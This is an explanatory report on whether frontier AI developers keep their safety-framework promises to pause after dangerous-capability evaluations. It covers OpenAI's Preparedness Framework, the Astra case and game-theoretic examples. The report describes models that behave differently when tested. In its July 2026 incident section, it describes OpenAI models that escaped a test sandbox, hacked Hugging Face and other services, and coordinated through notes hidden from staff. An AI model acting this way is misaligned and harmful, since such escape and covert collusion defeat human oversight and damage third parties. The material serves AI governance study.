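# Do AI developers do what they said they would after alarming evaluation results?

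## What developers have said they will do after alarming test results

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models for abilities that could help someone cause great harm, like making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Many of them have also published documents that say how they will respond to alarming results. Depending on the company and the severity of the result, they might add protections, postpone a release, or stop building the model. Regulators, auditors and the public now use these documents to find out what a developer has promised. It is harder to determine how well the documents predict what the developer will do.

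### Tests, thresholds and if-then commitments

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious damage. The test that would settle the matter is too dangerous to run. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the ideas behind the frameworks in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Testers would give people with no expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. In practice, testers use substitutes. They might set laboratory tasks that involve a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but more often (at least in 2024) they asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. This is quick and cheap, but answering questions is much easier for the model than helping a novice make and release a weapon.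 A model that fails the questions probably can't provide that help, while one that passes might or might not be able to.

Tests can understate a model's abilities if the testers prompt it badly or deny it useful tools, and overstate them if it memorised similar problems during training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

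A safety framework is a developer's published document on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The main component is usually an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if tests show X, we will do Y". The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires a response. The "then" is usually a set of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, restricting access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves, who could run it without the company's controls. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer is supposed to wait. A "pause" can mean stopping training, internal use or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*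 (2026), for instance, describes both pausing internal training and holding back a model.

In a made-up example, a company called Tarn has a framework with one threshold, which a model crosses if it could guide someone with an undergraduate science education through making a known biological weapon. Tarn promises not to release a model that crosses the threshold until an outside team has tried for four weeks to extract weapons advice from it and failed, and until the weights are on servers that a criminal gang could not plausibly break into.

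In March Tarn finishes a new model and gives it 200 questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. The model scores 52%, below the human specialists' average of 55% but above Tarn's alarm threshold of 45%. Tarn set the threshold low so that the warning would come before the danger, and the Carnegie Endowment primer calls this kind of gap a buffer.

Nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous. The threshold concerns helping a novice build a weapon, and the model has only answered a quiz. Tarn's safety staff therefore run a slower trial, in which forty novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, twenty with the model and twenty without. Nine people in the assisted group finish, against six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tarn must now make a determination, which is the developer's own decision about whether a model has reached the threshold. The safety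 staff want to treat the threshold as crossed because they can't rule it out, while the head of product sees no effect in the same numbers. The chief executive sides with the safety staff. The outside team then gets past the model's refusals within a week, so Tarn fixes the weaknesses and restarts the four-week period. The model goes on sale in July, though Tarn had planned to sell it in April.

The framework worked in this example, but Tarn wrote the threshold, chose the test, set the alarm, interpreted the result and judged its own security. The only outsiders with a say were a team Tarn hired. Real frameworks mostly work this way too. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

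### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a document setting out what a developer will do after alarming test results. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of these documents and dates the earliest, Anthropic's, to 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a beta version on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its framework on 17 May 2024.

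Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments turned a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it. Their strongest promise, as recorded in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing reduces the risk enough.

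The promise to halt dangerous models is plainly worded, but the surrounding text gives the companies a lot of room. They define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they judge whether the remaining risk falls below them. They may also change their approach as the science develops, so long as they publish their reasons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said that regulation would have to accompany it. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* (2024) quotes the view of researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that evaluations are "meaningless" unless somebody has the power to block a release.

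The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check, and it gives a first, crude measure of follow-through. Seven companies published theirs in the first seventeen days of February 2025, around the time of the French summit, though xAI's was a draft. That brought the total to twelve of the twenty signatories, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. The other eight missed the commitment, although it required only a document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with nothing published, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

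A framework doesn't necessarily contain an if-then commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve contain provisions for updating the framework.

### Where plan and conduct can part

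A trigger event is an occasion on which a test result or an incident met, or arguably met, the "if" part of a commitment. There are several ways for a company to depart from its plan before or after one, and only some of them look like breaking a promise. Tarn's bad spring could have gone like this:

1. Tarn doesn't run the test, or runs it after the release, or rushes it. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover when or how often to test. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4; the company's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, credited automation with striking "a good balance". He may be right. A faster test isn't necessarily a worse one, but outsiders have trouble telling the two apart.

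2. Tarn runs the test and does not declare the threshold crossed. Had the chief executive sided with the head of product, there would have been no determination, no delay and quite possibly no public sign that anything had been in dispute. Developers often rely on private, in-house tests, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out how difficult this makes it for third parties to verify a crossing.

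3. Tarn reinterprets the wording. Perhaps "guide someone through" turns out to mean "guide them better than last year's model would have". Under that reading each generation of models makes the next one look harmless. OpenAI's 2025 framework blocks this particular move by measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Other phrases are much looser. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" risks, and xAI's 2025 framework covers thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

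4. Tarn revises the plan before the trigger. In February, seeing how well the half-trained model is doing, it raises the threshold.

5. Tarn responds in part. It lets the outside team work for two weeks instead of four, or sells the model only to large businesses. Some frameworks build this option in: under Google DeepMind's first version, a company caught without safeguards would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols". When OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reported a delay of several weeks to parts of the release.

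6. Tarn does everything it promised. In 2025 several developers came at least close to this. They could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and Bengio and colleagues record that they applied the heightened safeguards as a precaution. How completely they did so is less clear, because outside assessments of compliance remain limited and no standard external audit exists.

Revisions create a problem for the obvious definition of follow-through, which is doing what the plan in force at the time of the trigger event required. Under that definition, a company that loosens its plan in February and obeys the looser plan after a trigger event in March has fully followed through.

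Companies do loosen their plans. Zhu traced individual commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and found 306 places where an existing commitment changed in substance. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to mention a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The newer version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", and the company announced the revision as a sharpening. When developers published an account of their changes, readers could not have identified 64% of the changes from it, by Zhu's stricter standard.

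Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if these are counted, weakenings make up slightly under half of all changes. Language models did much of the coding, using a codebook that Zhu wrote, and no second human coded independently. Developers can also have honest reasons for revising a commitment. A threshold written in 2023 may describe a danger that nobody now believes in, and the Seoul commitments explicitly allow for learning. Still, anyone who checks a company's conduct against only the current text will miss earlier changes.

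### Keeping a promise and predicting conduct

A developer could follow its framework after every trigger event without the framework having changed what it did. Political scientists have had a similar argument about treaties. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, and by the 1990s some scholars had concluded that enforcement didn't matter much. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accepted the compliance record but rejected that conclusion, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties reflects how little they require and is weak evidence that they change behaviour.

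The same problem arises with safety frameworks. If Tarn's chief executive would have delayed the model even without a published plan, perhaps out of conscience or fear of lawsuits, the delay counts as follow-through but shows little about the plan's influence. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. A company willing to delay without an incident might well delay after one, even if it had no framework.

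A plan can affect what a developer does long before any alarming test result. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic has said that its security and safety teams had to hire heavily to have the required safeguards ready in time. If so, the framework changed what the company was able to do when it needed those safeguards, even if it didn't change anyone's mind about what to do.

Strict plans might also predict caution without causing it, since perhaps only cautious companies write them. They would still be useful to someone who only wants to know what a developer will do next. But if a government made every developer write a strict plan, the reckless ones would copy the text and stay reckless.

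A vague plan also makes a developer's conduct hard to forecast, because nearly any conduct fits it. Before reading Tarn's framework, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that Tarn will delay a release by at least a month after an alarming test. If the framework promises only "appropriate steps", Tarn will keep its word whatever it does, so she learns nothing and stays at 30%. If it instead promises a delay of at least a month, and companies that make this promise keep it 60% of the time, she raises her forecast to 60%. The specific promise is much more useful to her, even though companies break it 40% of the time.

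Actual frameworks are often as vague as a promise to take "appropriate steps". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed all twelve frameworks, found commitments too vague to make company decisions easy to predict or to establish afterwards whether a company had kept its word. Some developers have also become more open about how binding their frameworks are. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), described the version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Such a plan can still be a sincere and even accurate forecast, but the company can change it without breaking a commitment, so a clean compliance record would be nearly worthless as evidence. The informative cases are those where a developer named a specific action in advance and then had a strong commercial reason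 not to take it when the result came in.

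## Why a sincere plan to stop might not be carried out

A developer can publish a sincere plan to stop after an alarming evaluation result and still prefer to continue when that result arrives. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is best for the planner when made but no longer best when the time comes to act on it.

### Good plans that nobody wants to carry out

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyzes this problem for governments. Its simplest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If the government announced that it would never pay for dams or levees, and people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is the better choice, and everyone can see that in advance. So unless a law forbids building there, people build houses and the army's engineers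 then build levees to protect them.

Patents raise the same problem. A government that wants inventions has to promise inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that considered only the present would cancel the patent. Few people seriously propose this, because future inventors would no longer trust the promise.

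Kydland and Prescott model any number of periods, but two are enough to show the problem. The government chooses a policy for each period, and people's actions in the first depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. A government planning in advance considers how its second-period policy will affect first-period behaviour. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so a government choosing afresh ignores this effect. It chooses the policy it originally planned only if expectations had no influence on what people did, or if what they did made no difference to the outcome. This can happen even when the government is honest and far-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott wrote that the failure is "not due to myopia".

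A promise to pause AI development fits this pattern fairly well. Early on, the promise may help the developer hire researchers who worry about safety, reassure business customers, or persuade a government that stricter rules can wait. The pause itself would come later, if at all, and by then the developer would already have received these benefits.

A model that can break into a well-defended network is probably also very good at the programming work that customers pay for. Alarming results will therefore tend to arrive when the developer has its most valuable product, and a pause will cost more than the developer would have guessed from an average year.

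### A pause in numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration. Tarn, the fictional company, has just had an alarming result. If it continues, it expects to suffer harm worth 4 from accidents, lawsuits and the like. If it pauses, it loses sales and some of its lead, a loss worth 2 if its rivals also pause and 6 if they don't.

| Cost to Tarn | Rivals pause | Rivals continue |
|---|---|---|
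| Tarn pauses | 2 | 6 |
| Tarn continues | 4 | 4 |

Tarn will pause if others do, because pausing with them costs 2 and continuing costs 4. It won't pause alone, because that costs 6. A promise to pause makes no difference by itself. But if breaking the promise carries a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a large customer, continuing costs 4 plus the penalty, so Tarn will pause alone if the penalty is above 2.

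Tarn could have made the promise sincerely. Suppose that being believed is worth 3 to it, and that it sees a one-in-four chance of an alarming result to which its rivals won't respond. Pausing alone would then leave it 2 worse off than continuing, an average loss of 0.5. Making and keeping the promise therefore leaves Tarn 2.5 better off than never promising. But when the result arrives, Tarn already has the 3, and it must choose between 4 for pausing and 6 for continuing. If staff and customers foresee this, they won't believe the promise and Tarn won't get the 3. Tarn should therefore welcome a penalty above 2 for breaking the promise, which it would expect never to incur.

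In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he merely says that this is his limit, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would leave him worse off than walking away, and he can convince the seller by showing him the bet. Schelling used similar reasoning to explain that textbooks list being sued among a corporation's legal privileges because a company that nobody can sue has trouble making promises that anyone will rely on.

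Schelling also noticed that the seller can find the third person and offer a modest sum to call off the bet. Similarly, whoever is supposed to penalize an AI developer might waive the penalty if they would prefer the company to continue. An investor might want that, and so might a government that worries about foreign competitors.

Tarn needs a smaller penalty if it thinks its rivals might pause too. If the chance that they pause is *q*, Tarn loses 6 − 4*q* on average by pausing, so it pauses if the penalty is above 2 − 4*q*. The penalty must be above 2 if there is no chance that the rivals pause, and above 1 if the chance is one in four. If the chance is above one in two, Tarn will pause without any penalty. In this sense, penalties and coordination can substitute for each other.

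A penalty on one company can even lead both companies to pause. Suppose Tarn has a single rival, Brack, with the same costs. They lose 2 each if both pause and 4 each if both continue, so both would prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to risk pausing alone and losing 6. If Tarn alone faces a penalty of 3 for continuing, it will pause whatever Brack does. Brack can see this, so it pauses too, even though it faces no penalty. Tarn then loses only 2 and doesn't have to pay the penalty.

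This result assumes that continuing costs a developer just as much when its rivals have stopped, which may not be true. If Tarn could pick up the customers of a paused Brack, continuing might cost it only 1, and it would abandon the joint pause unless the penalty was above 1. Coordination would then need penalties to work. Schemes such as the one Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) can combine coordination with penalties.

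The figures also include only Tarn's own potential losses. If continuing would cause a further loss of 20 for the public, that would change Tarn's decision only if Tarn felt morally bound to consider it, or a court or regulator forced it to.

### Judging one's own test

In the example everybody agrees that the alarming result has occurred, but in practice the developer usually runs the test and decides whether it has. Alaga and Schuett warned that developers might, "intentionally or not", test in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold. They linked this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

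A penalty for breaking the promise can lead a developer to call a result inconclusive instead of pausing. Suppose Tarn can avoid declaring the threshold crossed, but doing so adds 1 to its losses through arguments with its safety staff. With a penalty of 3 and no rivals pausing, it would lose 6 by pausing, 7 by openly breaking its promise, and 5 by calling the result inconclusive. Raising the penalty to 30 wouldn't change its choice. To get a pause, someone also has to increase what Tarn would lose by calling the result inconclusive, for instance by giving outsiders the test results.

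The threat of lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking hard for risks. At a May 2023 workshop on safety practices, participants pointed out that information about a risk a company has identified could become evidence against it in court.

Vague wording also makes it easier for a developer to back out of a commitment. Schelling wrote that a negotiator who has to retreat needs "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment", and a vague commitment is easy to reinterpret. In 1950 the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Few found the announcement credible, because the agency hadn't settled how much it would otherwise have given, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had been rewarded or punished. It would be similarly hard to tell whether a developer had kept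 a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Schelling's remedy was to tie commitments to visible acts and, where possible, to break them into small steps. He noted that colleges give frequent examinations so that failing a student doesn't depend on one grading decision at the end. A framework that requires nothing until a single threshold is reached, and then a complete halt, puts the whole commitment into one step. Smaller duties at lower thresholds would be easier to carry out, and outsiders would have several chances to see whether the company kept its word before it had to halt.

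### Reputation and new information

Even if no court penalizes a company for breaking its promise, safety researchers can resign and customers can leave. For a company that depends on a few hundred scarce specialists, that loss might easily exceed the 2 in the example. But concern for its reputation will only hold a company to its promise if people can see both what it promised and what it did. They also have to care more about the broken promise than about what they gain from it, and employees who own shares gain from an early release.

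The value of a reputation also depends on future dealings. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because the parties value their later dealings more than what they could get by cheating now. An executive who believes, rightly or wrongly, that the next model will decide which company dominates the industry may see little value in later dealings.

A company should sometimes depart from its plan, because it set the threshold badly or has learned something since. In the example, new evidence might cut the expected harm of continuing from 4 to 1. Even a joint pause would then be a waste from Tarn's point of view, and holding the company to its old promise would only penalise it for learning.

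A company with a bad reason for cancelling a pause will give the same explanation as a company with a good one. Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can make each action depend on what the planner observes, which suggests a partial solution. Tarn could write down in advance which evidence would cancel the pause, such as a trial of 200 novices in which the model made no measurable difference. This exception would be much more believable if Tarn wrote it before the result than if it came up with it a week later.

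### The case for if-then commitments, and the case against relying on them

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky mostly argues from what these commitments do before anyone has to pause. People who think dangerous AI is imminent and people who think it will never come can sign the same commitment, because the second group expects it to require little more than some testing. The commitment gives test designers a definite question to answer. It also helps companies schedule security work, since managers who expect a dangerous capability in two years know they need better security by then. And it lets companies try out rules that governments could later adopt.

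Karnofsky (2024) didn't expect anyone to get the rules right at once. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, he argued that releasing them early and improving them repeatedly was perhaps the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. In the primer, he imagined one to two years of voluntary commitments, then formal standards and outside audits, and regulation "as soon as two or so years from now", or about the end of 2026.

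Nearly all of these benefits arrive even if no company ever pauses, so one can support if-then commitments and still doubt that developers will stop when a commitment requires it. Karnofsky came close to that position. He wrote that voluntary commitments shouldn't be expected to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that developers would need stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a reason to treat his optimism with care, but his doubts deserve more weight because they run against that interest.

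Karnofsky also suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop adhering to its commitments if a rival that ignores such commitments is close to building more capable models. The clause is a reasonable way to avoid handing the lead to the least careful developer. In the example, however, it releases Tarn in roughly the case where pausing would leave it 6 worse off. Tarn is then committed to pausing only when Brack also pauses, and it would do that anyway. The promise might still reassure Brack and so help bring about a joint pause, but it gives a forecaster little reason to expect Tarn ever to pause alone.

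Other critics object to waiting for a trigger. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommended if-then commitments and cited the support of the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A reader asked whether this meant that developers should "race to the brink and hope" they could stop. The objection has force because the pressure to continue will probably be greatest at the brink. But stopping earlier would also be difficult, since companies would have to pause before an alarming result justified it, and they would presumably resist that even more.

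*Retroactive if-then commitments*, also on LessWrong, applies a cruder test. If someone in 2020 had listed the AI behaviours that should lead to a pause, the list might have included apparent deception or pretending to share the developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done or nearly done these things, so companies should now pause as if they had committed to it. Nobody made such a commitment, so this isn't evidence of broken promises, and it is easy to pick the right triggers in hindsight. Some of the imagined triggers might also have been poor. But the exercise shows how behaviour that would have sounded alarming in advance can become familiar by the time it arrives.

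### What people expected in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists on what AI companies should do, conducted before any developer had faced a serious trigger. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. One of the fifty statements was that companies "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Thirty-eight respondents strongly agreed, nine somewhat agreed, two were neutral and two disagreed. In total, 92% agreed, though Alaga and Schuett give the figure as 93%.

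This is strong agreement about what companies should do, but it is almost no evidence of what they will do. The word "sufficiently" is also so vague that both someone who would have paused in 2023 and someone who would pause only for a model on the verge of killing thousands could agree. Schuett and colleagues suspected that such abstract wording had raised agreement throughout the survey. They had also chosen people with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledged a probable bias toward experts they already knew.

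The 25 respondents from AI companies supported pausing somewhat less, averaging 1.36 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.91 for both the academics and the civil society respondents. The difference wasn't statistically significant in so small a sample, so it is only a hint, but one would expect less support from people whose employers would lose out from a pause.

Opinions on coordination were more mixed. Forty-nine of the 51 wanted companies to report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. Only 16 of the 38 who answered the question wanted a company to notify its competitors before it deployed a powerful model, the lowest support for any of the fifty practices. A company that will pause only if its rivals do needs to know what they are doing, but many of these experts did not endorse even routine notice of a deployment.

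Participants in the May 2023 workshop, which Schuett and colleagues organised alongside the survey, suggested that companies might give up profit for safety only if other companies did too. They also mentioned the familiar argument that a less responsible developer will build advanced AI first. Alaga and Schuett thought that money, prestige and national interests could outweigh public pressure to pause, especially when the stakes were high. They doubted that developers would sign a legally binding agreement, and noted that a company that did sign could still choose to pay the fine, since pausing might cost it billions of dollars in revenue. They wrote that even the participation of its main competitors might not persuade the company to pause.

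### Predictions to check against the record

If developers face incentives like Tarn's, they should keep less disruptive commitments much more often than more disruptive ones. Many will add a filter or restrict who can use a model. Fewer will delay a release by more than a few weeks, and hardly any will halt development.

A company's willingness to pause should depend heavily on its competitors. It should be more willing when its rivals must pause too, or when it is so far ahead that waiting would do it little harm, and least willing when a rival is a month behind. A company that wants to avoid a damaging pause will do better to change its plan before the result than to break it afterwards, so revisions should be most common in the months before a foreseeable trigger and should affect promises to pause more than other promises. If companies revised their plans purely because they had learned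 more, they should tighten some thresholds as well as loosen others, since some of the old ones will have been too lax.

Ambiguous results can also show whether a developer decides on the evidence alone. If it does, it should be just as likely to declare a threshold crossed whether or not its safeguards are ready. If it decides so as to avoid delay, it will declare the crossing "as a precaution" when the safeguards are already in place, and find the evidence inconclusive when declaring it would hold up its work for months.

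The strongest evidence against this theory would be a developer halting a valuable model for months while its rivals continued, though no law or contract required it to. A single case might reflect an unusual chief executive, or a company that cared more about its reputation than outsiders had realised. Several cases at different companies would mean that the 6 in the example was too high or that the informal penalties were much larger than the theory assumes.

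## OpenAI's pledge to halt at the Critical level and what it did with Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest danger level in its safety framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level. It released Astra 27 days later. Whether it kept the promise depends a good deal on how one interprets a line in a table and on what caused that summer's pauses.

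### The promise in 2023 and in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded risks as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, one of them cybersecurity. OpenAI would grade each model without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. The rule covered forecasts as well as results. In one example, staff discover a better way to prompt models and project that a model still in training will become critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training it until safeguards would hold the remaining risk at high and an outside auditor has confirmed this.

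The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the two lower grades and defined High and Critical by what a model can do without safeguards. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only the goal.

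| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws a Critical model can exploit | In all software projects | In many hardened critical systems |
| When development must stop | A model reaches Critical, or a forecast says it will | A model reaches Critical |
| When it may resume | Safeguards bring the risk down to high | OpenAI has specified standards that would meet a Critical level |
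| Safety work during the stop | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Condition for release | Remaining risk is medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

One of these changes made the framework stricter, since a model can now count as Critical without being able to break into everything. But the change to when OpenAI can resume development matters more. In 2023 it needed working safeguards first. Under the 2025 clause it must "halt further development" only until it has "specified" the standards that safeguards would have to meet. Read literally, this means OpenAI could resume within days, once it had written the standards, even if no safeguards met them yet.

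Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI also promised that any Critical model would have safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a written standard alone isn't enough. But OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also didn't specify whether it would halt work on just the one model, on its successors, or on every model of similar ability. A complete halt would even rule out training the dangerous model to behave better, which OpenAI presumably didn't intend.

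In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical standard. An appendix to its framework described safeguards and security controls for High models only, so OpenAI would have had to halt development of any model that reached Critical that month. OpenAI wrote that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. This suggested that the update would include the missing standard, but it was not a commitment, and the April 2025 text was still in force in August 2026.

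In May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European rules. The framework's top cybersecurity tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, but the framework has no halt clause. In it, OpenAI promised only that it wouldn't deploy a model whose remaining risk was unacceptable. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the promise to halt in that earlier document still stood.

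AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor and much better at addressing the danger of a model misbehaving inside the company. It also says the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI mostly left out how sure it must be that safeguards work. Both judgments held up fairly well in 2026.

### Who decides, and what a rival can change

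The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, appoints the group's members and chair. Leadership also makes the final decision and can do so without consulting the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and one of its committees can review decisions and demand reports. The 2023 version already included all of this except the board committee's role. No outsider has a vote, and in the 2025 version OpenAI promises outside testing only where it considers such testing warranted and feasible.

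The group also has instructions to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. In 2023 OpenAI had added that pausing would be a last resort. The group was therefore always unlikely to recommend a total halt, even though the table called for one.

The 2025 version also added a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in a risk area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

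Fortune (2025) reported that this meant OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium". That is roughly right, but the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released a very capable model if its safeguards were strong enough.

The rivals clause is narrower than the exception Karnofsky suggested, which would apply when a careless rival was merely close to building something more capable. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can stay "more protective" with very few. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this, so rivals can affect its decisions less visibly. OpenAI didn't invoke the rivals clause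 in its August and September statements on Astra.

### An early dispute over wording

The framework's first public test was at the High level. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The 2025 table requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, before such models are used at large scale inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI went ahead without these safeguards, breaking both its own plan and a new California law that requires developers to follow such plans.

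OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, since its less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

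The Midas Project had the better argument, though the text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The column that describes the risk mentions models that could evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. An appendix counts against OpenAI even more, because it lists a lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On that reading, OpenAI could meet the requirement by demonstrating that a model lacks autonomy, but the lack of autonomy wouldn't exempt OpenAI from the requirement.

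If OpenAI had intended the narrower rule all along, it could easily have corrected the sentence before the release. Instead, it explained what the sentence meant after someone accused it of a breach, which is the retreat by reinterpretation that Schelling described. The document OpenAI published for regulators three months later has no equivalent sentence. Its tiers describe capabilities but don't list the safeguards each tier requires.

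### July: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services that OpenAI didn't name. The models were being tested on their ability to exploit software flaws. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed.

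OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Five months earlier, OpenAI had been arguing about when it needed safeguards against this kind of behaviour.

These models were arguably already at the Critical level. They got into another company's systems by a route OpenAI hadn't foreseen, and the framework's definition of Critical covers new attack strategies that a model devises from a high-level goal. If the models met that definition, OpenAI's duty to halt began in July. They were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, but that matters little because the framework measures what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

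The case against a Critical rating is that the agents were following test instructions to develop exploits, and the target may not have been "hardened", a word the framework doesn't define. By 18 August OpenAI still hadn't published a full technical account or disclosed what it had asked the models to do, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the models met the Critical threshold. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the models behind the breach.

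OpenAI quickly suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release.

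### August and September: the Astra evaluation

Astra took no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that evaluations over the previous few days had led the company to conclude "last night" that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, except work that met stricter security requirements such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test it.

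In 2023, OpenAI had planned for more notice. Its worked example gave staff six months' warning, but Astra's evaluations and the conclusion all fell within about a week.

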